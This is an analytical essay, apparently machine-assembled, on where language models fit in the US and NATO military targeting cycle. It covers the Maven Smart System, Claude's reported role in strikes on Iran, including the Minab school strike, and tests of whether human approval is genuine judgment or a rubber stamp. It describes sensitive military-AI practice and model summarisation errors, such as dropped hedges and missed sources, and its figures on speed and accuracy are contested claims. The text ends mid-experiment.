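# Language models in military targeting: which steps they can assist without replacing human judgment

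## How a military strike is decided: the steps, the law and the people

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how to attack it, and assess the effects afterwards. Most of it is office work that relies largely on written material, such as intelligence reports, intercepted conversations, lists, legal opinions, briefings and orders. Language models, which are systems trained on text to answer questions, summarise, draft and operate other software, are therefore used in targeting, some of them inside the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. Whether they can help without replacing human judgment depends on the step, because people do very different things at different steps.

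This section starts with the American method because NATO's doctrine draws on it. The fullest open account is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a manual that US commanders must follow unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. A newer edition has replaced it, but only holders of a military access card can read current joint publications online, according to a doctrine chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025). The revision kept the outline of the targeting cycle. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still includes one exam on phases 1 and 2 and another on phases 3 to 6.

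In this doctrine, a target is anything that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. It can be a building, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual, such as a network. Its importance depends on how much its loss would help achieve the commander's objectives, and the Joint Chiefs warn staffs against "simply servicing a list of targets". The action need not be lethal and can include jamming, a cyber operation or a meeting with a local leader.

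The joint force commander has the central role and leads forces from several services in one operation. An intelligence staff gathers and analyses information about the enemy, and an operations staff runs the fighting. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on legality but does not make the decision. Component commanders for air, land and sea serve under the joint force commander and control the aircraft, guns and missiles.

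### The six phases

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives, guidance and intent | Direction from the President and the Secretary of Defense; analysis of the mission | Objectives, priorities, delegated powers, measures of success | Joint force commander |
| 2. Target development and prioritisation | The objectives; intelligence on the adversary | Target files, lists of validated targets, a draft priority list | Joint force commander, or a board acting for the commander |
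| 3. Capabilities analysis | Validated targets and their weak points | Pairings of weapon and target, with estimates of effect and civilian harm | Component commander, on staff advice |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | The draft list, condensed target files, the state of friendly forces | An approved priority list and orders to units | Joint force commander for the list; component commanders for their plans |
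| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Orders; the latest intelligence | Detailed plans, then a strike or a cancellation | Whoever holds the power to approve engagement under the commander's guidance |
| 6. Combat assessment | Mission reports and fresh intelligence | Findings on damage, weapon performance and civilian harm; advice on striking again | Staffs recommend; a commander decides on any new strike |

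Staffs often run several phases at once, so the numbers describe a logic more than a timetable.

In phase 2, analysts make most of the judgments about what a possible target is. They begin with whole systems, such as an air defence network, which consists of radars, missile sites, airfields and command posts. An airfield in turn depends on fuel, munitions and runways. For each part, they estimate how much the system depends on it, how quickly the enemy could repair or replace it, and how hard it would be to damage. When a particular building or unit looks worth pursuing, they open an electronic folder on it, called the target file. Once the file meets a minimum standard, the building or unit goes on a list of candidates.

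Two checks can follow. Vetting determines whether the intelligence describes the place accurately, and validation determines whether striking it would be lawful and would serve the commander's objectives. Every candidate goes through validation, usually before a board. Vetting by the national intelligence agencies is optional, so a target can reach the approved list without any outside agency having rechecked what it is. The commander requests this vetting where the risk of a mistaken description is high or where a place may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs advise against requesting it every time because the agencies could not handle the load. The agencies' replies do not bind the commander.

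Validated targets go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if strikes on them must meet certain conditions, such as using no cluster munitions. A separate no-strike list names places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack unless those places lose their protection. The intelligence staff keeps the no-strike list and the operations staff keeps the target lists, so a building's status can depend on both staffs having the same up-to-date information about it.

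In phase 3, specialists match weapons to the weak points they have found, rule out infeasible options, and estimate effects, including harm to civilians, which certified staff forecast using a set method. If the forecast harm exceeds the limits for the theatre, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs add that nobody may decide a strike with possible civilian losses "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

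The sign-off most people imagine comes in phase 4, when the commander approves, rejects or amends the draft list of priority targets. Staff first condense the detailed target folders into short briefs, because nobody could read them all. The commander should also weigh the intelligence that would be lost if a target were destroyed. For example, listening to an enemy radio station may be more useful than destroying it.

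In phase 5, the units that will carry out the mission work out routes and timings, and staffs check whether each planned target still serves the objectives and is still at the location recorded in its file. The assessment in phase 6 starts with physical damage, then moves on to the harder questions of whether the target still works and whether the system it belonged to works without it. The findings inform the next round of targeting.

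### Targets that turn up at short notice

Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about and have planned to strike, either at a set time or on call. Dynamic targeting covers those that appear, move or become important during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. A missile launcher leaving its shelter is a typical example. The two categories overlap, because crews normally strike on-call targets by the dynamic method even though planners prepared the attack in advance.

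The dynamic method is a shorter sequence inside phase 5: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Finding means detecting something that may be a target, and fixing means positively identifying it and locating it precisely enough for a weapon. Sensors then track it. The decision comes in the fourth step, "target", when staff validate the target, check the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when force is allowed), estimate civilian harm, pick a weapon and obtain approval. This step may last minutes, but it includes much of the work that takes days in phases 2, 3 and 4. Engaging means passing the order and carrying it out, and assessing is a first look at the result.

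The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same general diligence in both kinds of targeting but accept a less detailed file for dynamic targeting. A target is ready when there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, and someone must judge what is enough. They add that a single aircraft with both sensors and weapons may perform nearly the whole sequence itself, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

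The US Army uses another sequence at brigade and division level: decide, detect, deliver, assess. Jesse Crifasi, a retired Army targeting officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, calls it the service's doctrinal cornerstone for bringing fires together. "Decide" means working out what the enemy may do, which effects to seek and which weapons get priority. "Detect" means recognising the targets, "deliver" means pairing them with weapons and timing the attack, and "assess" means estimating the damage. Army staffs decide what kinds of target they want before looking for them, whereas in the joint sequence approval comes after a target is found. Someone must still recognise a particular truck or gun as one of the chosen kind.

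NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) keeps the six phases, with some differences that affect who makes which judgments. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body, approves the broad sets of targets from which commanders may choose. NATO leaves vetting to member states, but its definition of validation includes the accuracy and credibility of the sources, which are not in the American definition. Assessment must include a way of tracking civilian casualties. At the tactical level, NATO adds a step called "exploit" between engaging and assessing. The United States entered formal reservations on several points, including a gender adviser's review before validation, for which it has no equivalent.

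### Three legal duties

The law of armed conflict places many limits on attack. Three of them run through the targeting cycle.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A description that was correct five years ago therefore does not establish that an object is a military objective now. Staff apply this rule in phase 2, when they validate the target, and again in phase 5, when they identify it before the strike.

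Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Staff forecast the harm in phase 3, and the commander weighs it against the anticipated advantage in phase 4. For a dynamic target, both happen in the "target" step of phase 5.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions required in an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the objective is not civilian, and must take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods. What is feasible depends on the time and means available. The duty to verify applies mainly in phase 2, and the duty governing the choice of weapon mainly in phase 3. In phase 5, an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes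 apparent that the target is not a lawful one. A duty of constant care to spare civilians applies throughout planning and attack.

The United States is not a party to the Protocol. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis in Just Security, treats the definition of a military objective and Article 57 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. American doctrine includes all three duties in its own words and defines a military objective almost exactly as the treaty does, but its broad interpretation of "military action" includes things that sustain a war effort.

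The disagreement is about how to classify objects whose use is uncertain. Article 52 of the Protocol presumes that an object normally used for civilian purposes is civilian if its use is in doubt. In its reservations to NATO doctrine, the United States denied that customary law contains this presumption, arguing that it could demand more certainty than combat allows. Just Security, however, cites the Defense Department's own *Law of War Manual* for the view that a school is presumptively civilian. The United States also regards an attack as satisfying the duty of distinction if it rests on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. Compliance then depends largely on whether the belief was reasonable, which depends on what the staff looked at and how recently.

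### One building, from first report to strike

In an invented case, a driver on an intercepted phone call complains about unloading at a cold store after midnight. A linguist has to decide whether the driver's word means crates or refrigeration units, and chooses crates. The town has two cold stores, so an analyst works out which one the driver meant. Another analyst finds military lorries outside it in pictures from two nights out of five. A colleague combines this with older reports and concludes that the building holds parts for attack drones.

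Once the cold store has a file, a target analyst estimates that losing it would slow drone assembly by ten days and nominates it as a target. Somebody checks the no-strike list, which includes a clinic 80 metres away but not the cold store. Someone then reads on a trader's website that the eastern half still stores food for the town market. Because the building may have a civilian use, the staff asks the agencies to vet the target. Four days later, the agencies reply with moderate confidence that the western half is probably a military depot, and add that they know little about the rest.

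The validation board accepts the target but restricts the strike to the western half, at night. Weapons specialists choose one small bomb. Their colleagues forecast zero to two civilian deaths at night and up to fifteen by day. Planners rank the target 31st out of 40, just high enough that they expect to reach it.

At the briefing, the cold store gets one line: drone-parts depot, night strike, low expected civilian harm. The commander approves the list.

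By this point about ten people have made a judgment about the building, and the commander has seen the combined result but almost none of the evidence. The commander can refuse to approve the strike, but nothing in that one line would prompt a refusal. The agencies wrote "probably" in their reply, but the word was missing from the briefing. If the linguist was wrong about the crates, the ranking, the choice of weapon and the estimate of advantage all rest on a false description of the building, however carefully they were made.

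The officer controlling the mission still has to decide whether to go ahead. On the night of the strike, a new picture shows two buses parked at the eastern end. They might belong to the depot, or to families looking for shelter, so the officer postpones the strike. The next night the buses have gone, and an aircraft drops the bomb. By morning analysts can see that the western roof has collapsed. It will take weeks to establish whether drone assembly has slowed, and possibly longer to find out whether anyone was sleeping inside.

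### Questions with an answer, and questions of weight

Several of the questions here are factual: what the crates hold, which cold store the driver meant, how old the pictures are, whether the coordinates fall on the western half, and whether the clinic is on the list. Two competent people who disagree about any of these can settle the matter with better evidence. They can test a language model's answer in the same way, by checking it against the recording, the image or the register, provided that the evidence does not come from the model and that they have time to look.

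Evidence cannot settle whether delaying drone assembly by ten days justifies a real chance of killing two people, though it can improve the estimates of the delay and the risk. The same is true of whether to rank the depot above a bridge, or whether destroying it is worth losing a source of intelligence. People can weigh such things well or badly and can be asked for their reasons, but no record would show that their answer was correct. This is presumably why the Joint Chiefs of Staff will not let a number determine the decision.

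Forecasts fit neither description well. Nobody can verify a forecast that a strike will kill between zero and two people until after the strike, and then only if someone counts the deaths.

The legal duties also combine questions of fact and judgment. Distinction is mostly factual, but how sure an attacker must be before calling a building military is a matter of judgment, and the dispute over the presumption of civilian status is about that threshold. Proportionality requires a person to weigh expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, using facts and forecasts about each. Taking precautions can involve knowing that a newer image exists and judging whether there is time to wait for it.

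In other cases, the answer to a question is easy to find, but no one looks it up. On 28 February 2026, in the first wave of US and Israeli strikes on Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab and killed at least 165 people, most of them children. According to press reports of a preliminary US inquiry, American forces were probably responsible, and the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building as part of the naval base next door. The school had been fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and its playground and painted walls were visible in commercial satellite images. Just Security's analysis places the likely failure in phase 2 and finds that a lawyer relying on the same label to review the target would not have caught the mistake.

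## What language models do inside targeting software

A language model alone would have no information about the cold store in the invented case, because the building never appeared in its training text. Engineers first have to connect the model to the reports, databases and images that the staff already have, and much of what can go wrong depends on how they do this.

Suppose the analyst asks which buildings near the town had military lorries outside at night this month. The software passes the question to the model, along with a description of the available databases and programs. The model writes a database query, and the database runs it and returns the matching rows. The model can also trigger a search of written reports, which returns the passages that seem closest to the question, or start other programs, such as one that lists the aircraft within range. It then drafts a reply from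 the results. Engineers call the search "retrieval" and the use of other programs "tool calling". They usually call a model that chains several such steps an "agent".

Anyone who can read the model's query can see that it covered one week when the question said a month. Missed search results are harder to notice. If a search fails to return the trader's website, which shows that half the building holds food for the market, the reply lacks that fact but reads just as smoothly. The model can also change the strength of a claim when drafting, so that lorries on two nights out of five become "regular military deliveries". The analyst could catch that by opening the pictures, but nothing in the sentence suggests a need to.

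The more kinds of questions a system takes, the harder it is to know in advance which ones it answers well. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, do not object in principle to language models in decision-support systems, software that informs or recommends while a person formally decides. But they were concerned about early demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that would identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. Testers cannot cover such a product as they would a tool with one job, and a chat window encourages people to try it on untested tasks.

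### Labels on pictures

Computer vision, an older kind of AI in the same software, has the narrower job of labeling objects in satellite and drone images. The Maven Smart System then puts a yellow box around each possible target, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The label and the object are on the same screen, so an analyst can compare them in seconds and confirm or correct the label. To check a language model's sentence, such as "the building serves as a depot," the analyst has to open the reports behind it and work out whether any are missing.

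Testers can measure how accurately a system labels objects because each label is either right or wrong. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. In 2021, an experimental Air Force system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence rating was 90%. The general who disclosed the result blamed the training data.

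These figures are at least two years old, and the Pentagon may have replaced the models they describe, so they cannot show how well Maven recognised anything in Iran. They are still a useful kind of evidence because they give a success rate for a defined task, with a human rate for comparison and a separate rate for bad conditions. A single figure of that kind is hard to imagine for an assistant that answers whatever people type, but testers could score one narrow use at a time, for example by checking whether a summary keeps every "probably" in its sources.

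### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to the armed forces, at first by sorting drone video. Google withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industrial partner. The project grew into a software platform called the Maven Smart System. The project's image-recognition models are only one of the platform's feeds, although news reports tend to call all of it "Maven".

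CSIS based its account on public demonstrations, interviews in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and unpublished Palantir documents. The platform puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. At Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS the number has grown significantly since. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

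In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a target detected by the software and views nearby forces that could strike it. An algorithm proposes and ranks the options, which the user compares by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches its effect on the same screen. This combines work from phases 2, 3, 5 and 6 of the joint targeting cycle. CSIS's description of the demonstration does not include vetting, the no-strike list or legal advice. Doctrine requires staff to validate every target, so these checks presumably happen earlier or elsewhere, but omitting them from a demonstration makes the whole process look faster than it is.

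Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them. Croxton (2026) reports a looser count of "six, eight, ten" in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Merging the systems saves time, but it may also remove some chances to catch a mistake, since a person who moves a detection from one screen to another at least has to look at it. CSIS believes Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and staffing, and it reports no error rates.

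Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform is the layer that connects language models to all this. CSIS describes three tools from the company's documents:

- Maven Threads lets users analyse documents that they upload.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets people build and release functions that run on a language model, without writing code.

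On that description, the analyst could use Threads to ask questions about a folder of reports on the cold store, and an assistant from Agent Studio to bring in the lorry detections. With Logic, a colleague could build a function that drafts a target file whenever enough lorries appear at one address. Logic makes the scope problem worse, because an office that tested the platform in January would know nothing about a function built in March. Another feature helps staff find the rules on what intelligence they may share with allies, which is much further from the decision to strike.

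Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described more ambitious uses to Manson. He said language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections, help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, and help them develop courses of action, which are proposed plans for achieving an objective. A 2023 Palantir video showed an assistant proposing courses of action in an imaginary battle, and a Palantir blog post from March 2026 described an agent that took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Both are illustrations from a company that sells the software, and they don't establish what staffs do with the tools in a war.

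The number of Maven users has grown quickly. A May 2024 contract was meant to extend the system to thousands of people at five combatant commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The National Guard Bureau is among the recent additions, so many of these users probably never handle a target.

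### How much faster, and who says so

CSIS states that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before the system existed. It gives no source for the earlier rate. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, treats the 1,000 as a claim but accepts that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at such a rate in its modern history. Stanley later credited Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which matches the White House's count. That is about 340 a day, roughly a third of the opening rate. The start was probably fast partly because staffs had prepared many of the first targets in advance. Maven speeds up the last day of planning and should not get credit for the years of work on target files that came before it.

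The best-known staffing figure comes from the US Army 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff behind it. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* attributes the finding to a Georgetown University study. This is better evidence than a sales claim, but an exercise involves no real civilians, and the quoted passage does not compare how many mistakes the two cells made. The saving also has little to do with the language model later added to Maven, because Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks.

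The only figure for language models alone comes from an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who told Manson that the models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. CSIS relays the claim without saying which part of the process was timed, so its account does not show whether the models sped up the reading of reports or the decisions that follow.

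Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a far larger claim in October: planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). If those 50 people worked 40-hour weeks, they spent about four hours on each strike, while the one person now spends about 14 seconds. Nobody can examine the evidence on a target in 14 seconds, so if the claim is accurate, either other people have already made the judgments about each target or nobody makes them, and Sankar's figure doesn't show which.

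In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials say that the systems largely performed as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official quoted in the article, adds that the software does not address whether more strikes bring victory closer. The commander considers that question in phase 1 of the targeting cycle and cannot answer it by counting the targets struck.

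### What Claude did in the Iran war

Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Claude powered Maven's language functions when the war began. Accounts differ on what Claude did in Maven.

According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude inside it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. The Guardian added that the same Palantir system recommends weapons and uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. Livingstone, however, attributes the ranking and the drafting of legal justifications to Claude itself. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. He adds that after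 a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Stanley, the official Klare quotes on how the software works, was describing Maven as a whole.

*AI in Iran*, a report from the defence market-research firm Forecast International, argues that this coverage gives Claude too large a role. Vincent Carchidi, who wrote it, relies partly on Shashank Joshi of The Economist and the historian Kevin Baker. Joshi describes an intelligence staff that builds a database of thousands of possible targets, and Baker points out that the software for combining data and assessing damage is older than language models. Carchidi concludes that Claude was a late addition that helped to coordinate other modules, and that Maven could run without it, with more manual steps. In his account, Claude did not detect objects or directly recommend targets, and people select every target.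 He admits that the description of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative.

Palantir's emphasis has shifted too. In March, Sankar said that people would look back on the war as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). In October, when an interviewer raised the Minab school strike, he denied that AI picks the targets. The two statements are compatible, but the company stands to benefit from both.

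The press reports and the sceptics may conflict less than they seem to, because "ranking targets" can describe two different operations. An officer might ask for the radar stations in a district in order of priority. Claude could turn the request into a database query that sorts the stations by priorities analysts had already assigned. The officer could then run the query again and trace each priority to the analyst who set it. Or Claude could read the files and rank the stations itself. That list would look the same to the officer, but there would be no formula to inspect, and the same request might produce a different order the next day. The published accounts do not make clear whether Claude did one or both.

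Officials have confirmed that US forces used Maven to help choose targets and the weapons to strike them. Several outlets describe a more modest role for Claude. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish, describes it as a tool for analysing intelligence data through Maven, and The Information reported in March 2026 that Palantir's customers used Anthropic's models to find patterns in large volumes of classified data. No one has proven that Claude's own output put any particular target on a list. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school in Minab as a target, but according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the Pentagon has not published its inquiry and AI's role is unresolved. RUSI also finds it unclear how much human oversight there was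 of the AI functions in Iran.

### The models in use now, and systems elsewhere

Claude is no longer part of Maven. After a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". He told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than either (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Sankar's department-wide list also includes Google's models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

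According to Sankar, users who build applications choose the model themselves. Two analysts could therefore ask different models the same question about the same building and get different answers. Anyone who later investigated a mistake would need a record of which model and version produced the text. Tests of Claude would also be weak evidence of how its replacements perform. Michael's comparison covers only what users like and how fast the models respond, neither of which shows which model makes fewer mistakes about a building.

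Outside the United States, the evidence is strongest for NATO, whose communications agency acquired Maven in March 2025, according to Forecast International. Probasco and colleagues list several other products that companies were offering by 2024. The American company Scale AI offers Donovan, a chatbot that customers can adapt with classified data. The French company Thales offers Anticipe, which combines a wargaming tool with machine learning, and the Chinese company StarSee advertises a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". Advertisements show what armies might buy, but they are weak evidence of what any army uses to choose targets. RUSI names China, Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom among the countries whose militaries use AI in targeting, but it does not separate language models from older kinds of AI.

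## When an approval is a judgment and when it is a rubber stamp

The commander approved the strike on the cold store as part of a list, having seen one line about it. The approval alone does not show whether the commander exercised judgment. An approval is a judgment if the person has the evidence, time and competence to decide, has the power to refuse, and would answer differently if the facts were different. It is a rubber stamp if the person would have approved whether or not the recommendation was right. The two look the same when the recommendation is right, so telling them apart requires examining the conditions in which the person worked or finding out what the person does with a wrong recommendation.

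### Five tests

A reviewer needs evidence that did not come from the model. To check a summary of the intercepted phone call, an analyst needs the recording, or a transcript that a linguist made without the model's help. A second summary from the same model does not help, and neither does a citation to a report the analyst is not cleared to open. Omissions are harder to check for. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes workflows in which AI determines which options reach a commander before the commander has weighed any of them. A commander could read all 40 files on a list and still not know about a better target that the software left off.

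The reviewer also needs enough time to examine the evidence. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, a thousand targets need 500 hours of checking, or 25 hours from each of 20 reviewers, who must therefore start well before the day of the strikes. According to Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, one Israeli officer reported reviews of 20 seconds per target in Gaza, which would not be enough. However, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think early reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong.

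A competent reviewer knows both the subject and the tool. A military lawyer may be able to weigh civilian harm against military advantage but unable to notice that the model mistranslated "refrigeration units" as "crates". Someone who speaks the language could notice the error, but might not know that the model tends to drop words like "probably".

Reviewers must be able to refuse in practice as well as on paper. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a memo to a superior who wants more targets, most people will refuse only when they are very sure. In Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official says that about two weeks into a conflict, staffs are working through their lists and commanders start demanding new targets. Reviewers must also be free to say they don't know, as the intelligence agencies partly did about the eastern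 half of the cold store.

Finally, before anyone knows the result of the strike, the reviewer should record what they looked at and why they approved it, giving a reason other than "agreed with the system." If a language model also drafts the reasons, an investigator will learn little from the record about what the reviewer thought.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers and arms-control campaigners use a related idea, "meaningful human control", which became prominent in the debate about autonomous weapons. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) explains why putting a person "in the loop" does not guarantee such control. The person may not understand the system, may be unable to monitor every step, may be too slow to intervene, or may trust the machine too much. The tests of evidence, time and competence would also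 detect most of these failures.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the first, "tracking", as the system's behaviour responding to the human's reasons. The second, "tracing", requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

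These conditions apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines, whereas the five tests apply to one person's approval, so the results can differ. A ship's crew might have meaningful control over an automatic defence system because they understand it well and switch it on only in open sea, even though nobody judges each incoming missile. But every reviewer in a targeting office might pass all five tests while the software steadily sends them the kinds of target that are easiest to detect, a selection no commander asked for. The five tests are more useful for deciding whether a particular approval was a judgment. They also fill a gap in official policy because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems.

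### How a more accurate tool can leave more errors

Let N be the number of targets that a staff nominates, e the share of them that are wrong, and d the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. If the force strikes everything that reviewers approve, the expected number of wrong strikes is:

N × e × (1 − d)

All the figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | N | e | d | Wrong nominations | Expected wrong strikes |
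|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small list, careful checking | 100 | 2% | 80% | 2 | 0.4 |
| Better tool, longer list, equally careful checking | 1,000 | 1% | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| Better tool, longer list, hurried checking | 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 10 | 8 |
| Checking needed to get back to 0.4 | 1,000 | 1% | 96% | 10 | 0.4 |

The tool in the third row makes half as many mistakes per target as the staff in the first row, but the number of wrong strikes is 20 times as high. Part of the increase comes from striking more targets. The risk of a wrong strike per nominated target also doubles, from 0.4% to 0.8%, because reviewers miss four times as large a share of the errors.

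The better tool would reduce wrong strikes if the staff kept the list at 100 targets and reviewers still caught more than 60% of the errors. The problem arises when a force uses the tool to lengthen the list without adding reviewers.

The catch rate may also fall because the tool is accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), who reported that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who has opened 200 files and found nothing wrong has less reason to check the next one carefully. So e and d are not independent, and a commander cannot work out how much checking the tool needs from its accuracy alone. In a civilian example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), two AI systems differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, but to reach a 76% reliability target, people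 had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

An approval is informative only if reviewers approve wrong targets less often than valid ones. Suppose careful and hurried reviewers both approve 98% of valid targets, but careful reviewers approve 20% of wrong ones and hurried reviewers approve 80%. Careful reviewers are then 4.9 times as likely to approve a valid target as a wrong one, while hurried reviewers are only 1.2 times as likely. If 1% of nominated targets are wrong, approval lowers the chance that a target is wrong to about 0.2% with careful reviewers, but only to about 0.8% with hurried ones.

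The two offices would look almost the same from outside, since the careful one approves 97.2% of all nominations and the hurried one 97.8%. A high approval rate with a few refusals is therefore weak evidence of either rubber-stamping or judgment. Telling them apart requires knowing how reviewers treat the wrong targets, and nobody has a list of those in a war.

The formula covers only mistakes of fact. When the approver must weigh military gain against harm, such as whether delaying drone assembly by ten days justifies a risk to two civilians, the approval still has to be tested by whether the approver had enough time, could refuse and recorded their reasons.

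### When the reviewer and the model read the same record

Suppose an outdated database entry lists a building as a military depot. The model reads the entry and writes "depot". A conscientious reviewer checks the same database, sees "depot" and approves. For this kind of mistake, d is zero, and giving the reviewer another hour with the database would not help. The outdated label on the school in Minab appears to have been this kind of mistake.

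A staff's overall catch rate therefore depends on where the errors come from. If six out of ten wrong nominations come from the model misreading accurate records and four come from inaccurate records, reviewers who check perfectly against the records will catch the first six but find no discrepancies in the other four. To catch those, they need a source outside the records, such as a new satellite image, a local map or a phone call to the analyst who made the entry.

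A controlled test with AI reviewers illustrates how much independent checking matters. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked short financial briefs about three companies. Some briefs contained planted errors, and the model could look up lines in the companies' official statements only a set number of times. It caught none of the errors with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Each figure is based on 25 faulty drafts, and the test does not show how people would perform. The official statements were also correct; if the error had been in them, the look-ups would have confirmed it.

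### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good reason to follow it. Air defence crews have made both mistakes. In 2003, faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, add that the crews defaulted to the automatic settings as an established practice. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew were under extreme stress and rejected the ship's combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

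In Horowitz and Kahn's survey experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from an AI or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those with the most background. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice, and could then keep the answer or change it. The researchers randomized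 whether the advice came from an AI or a human and whether it was right.

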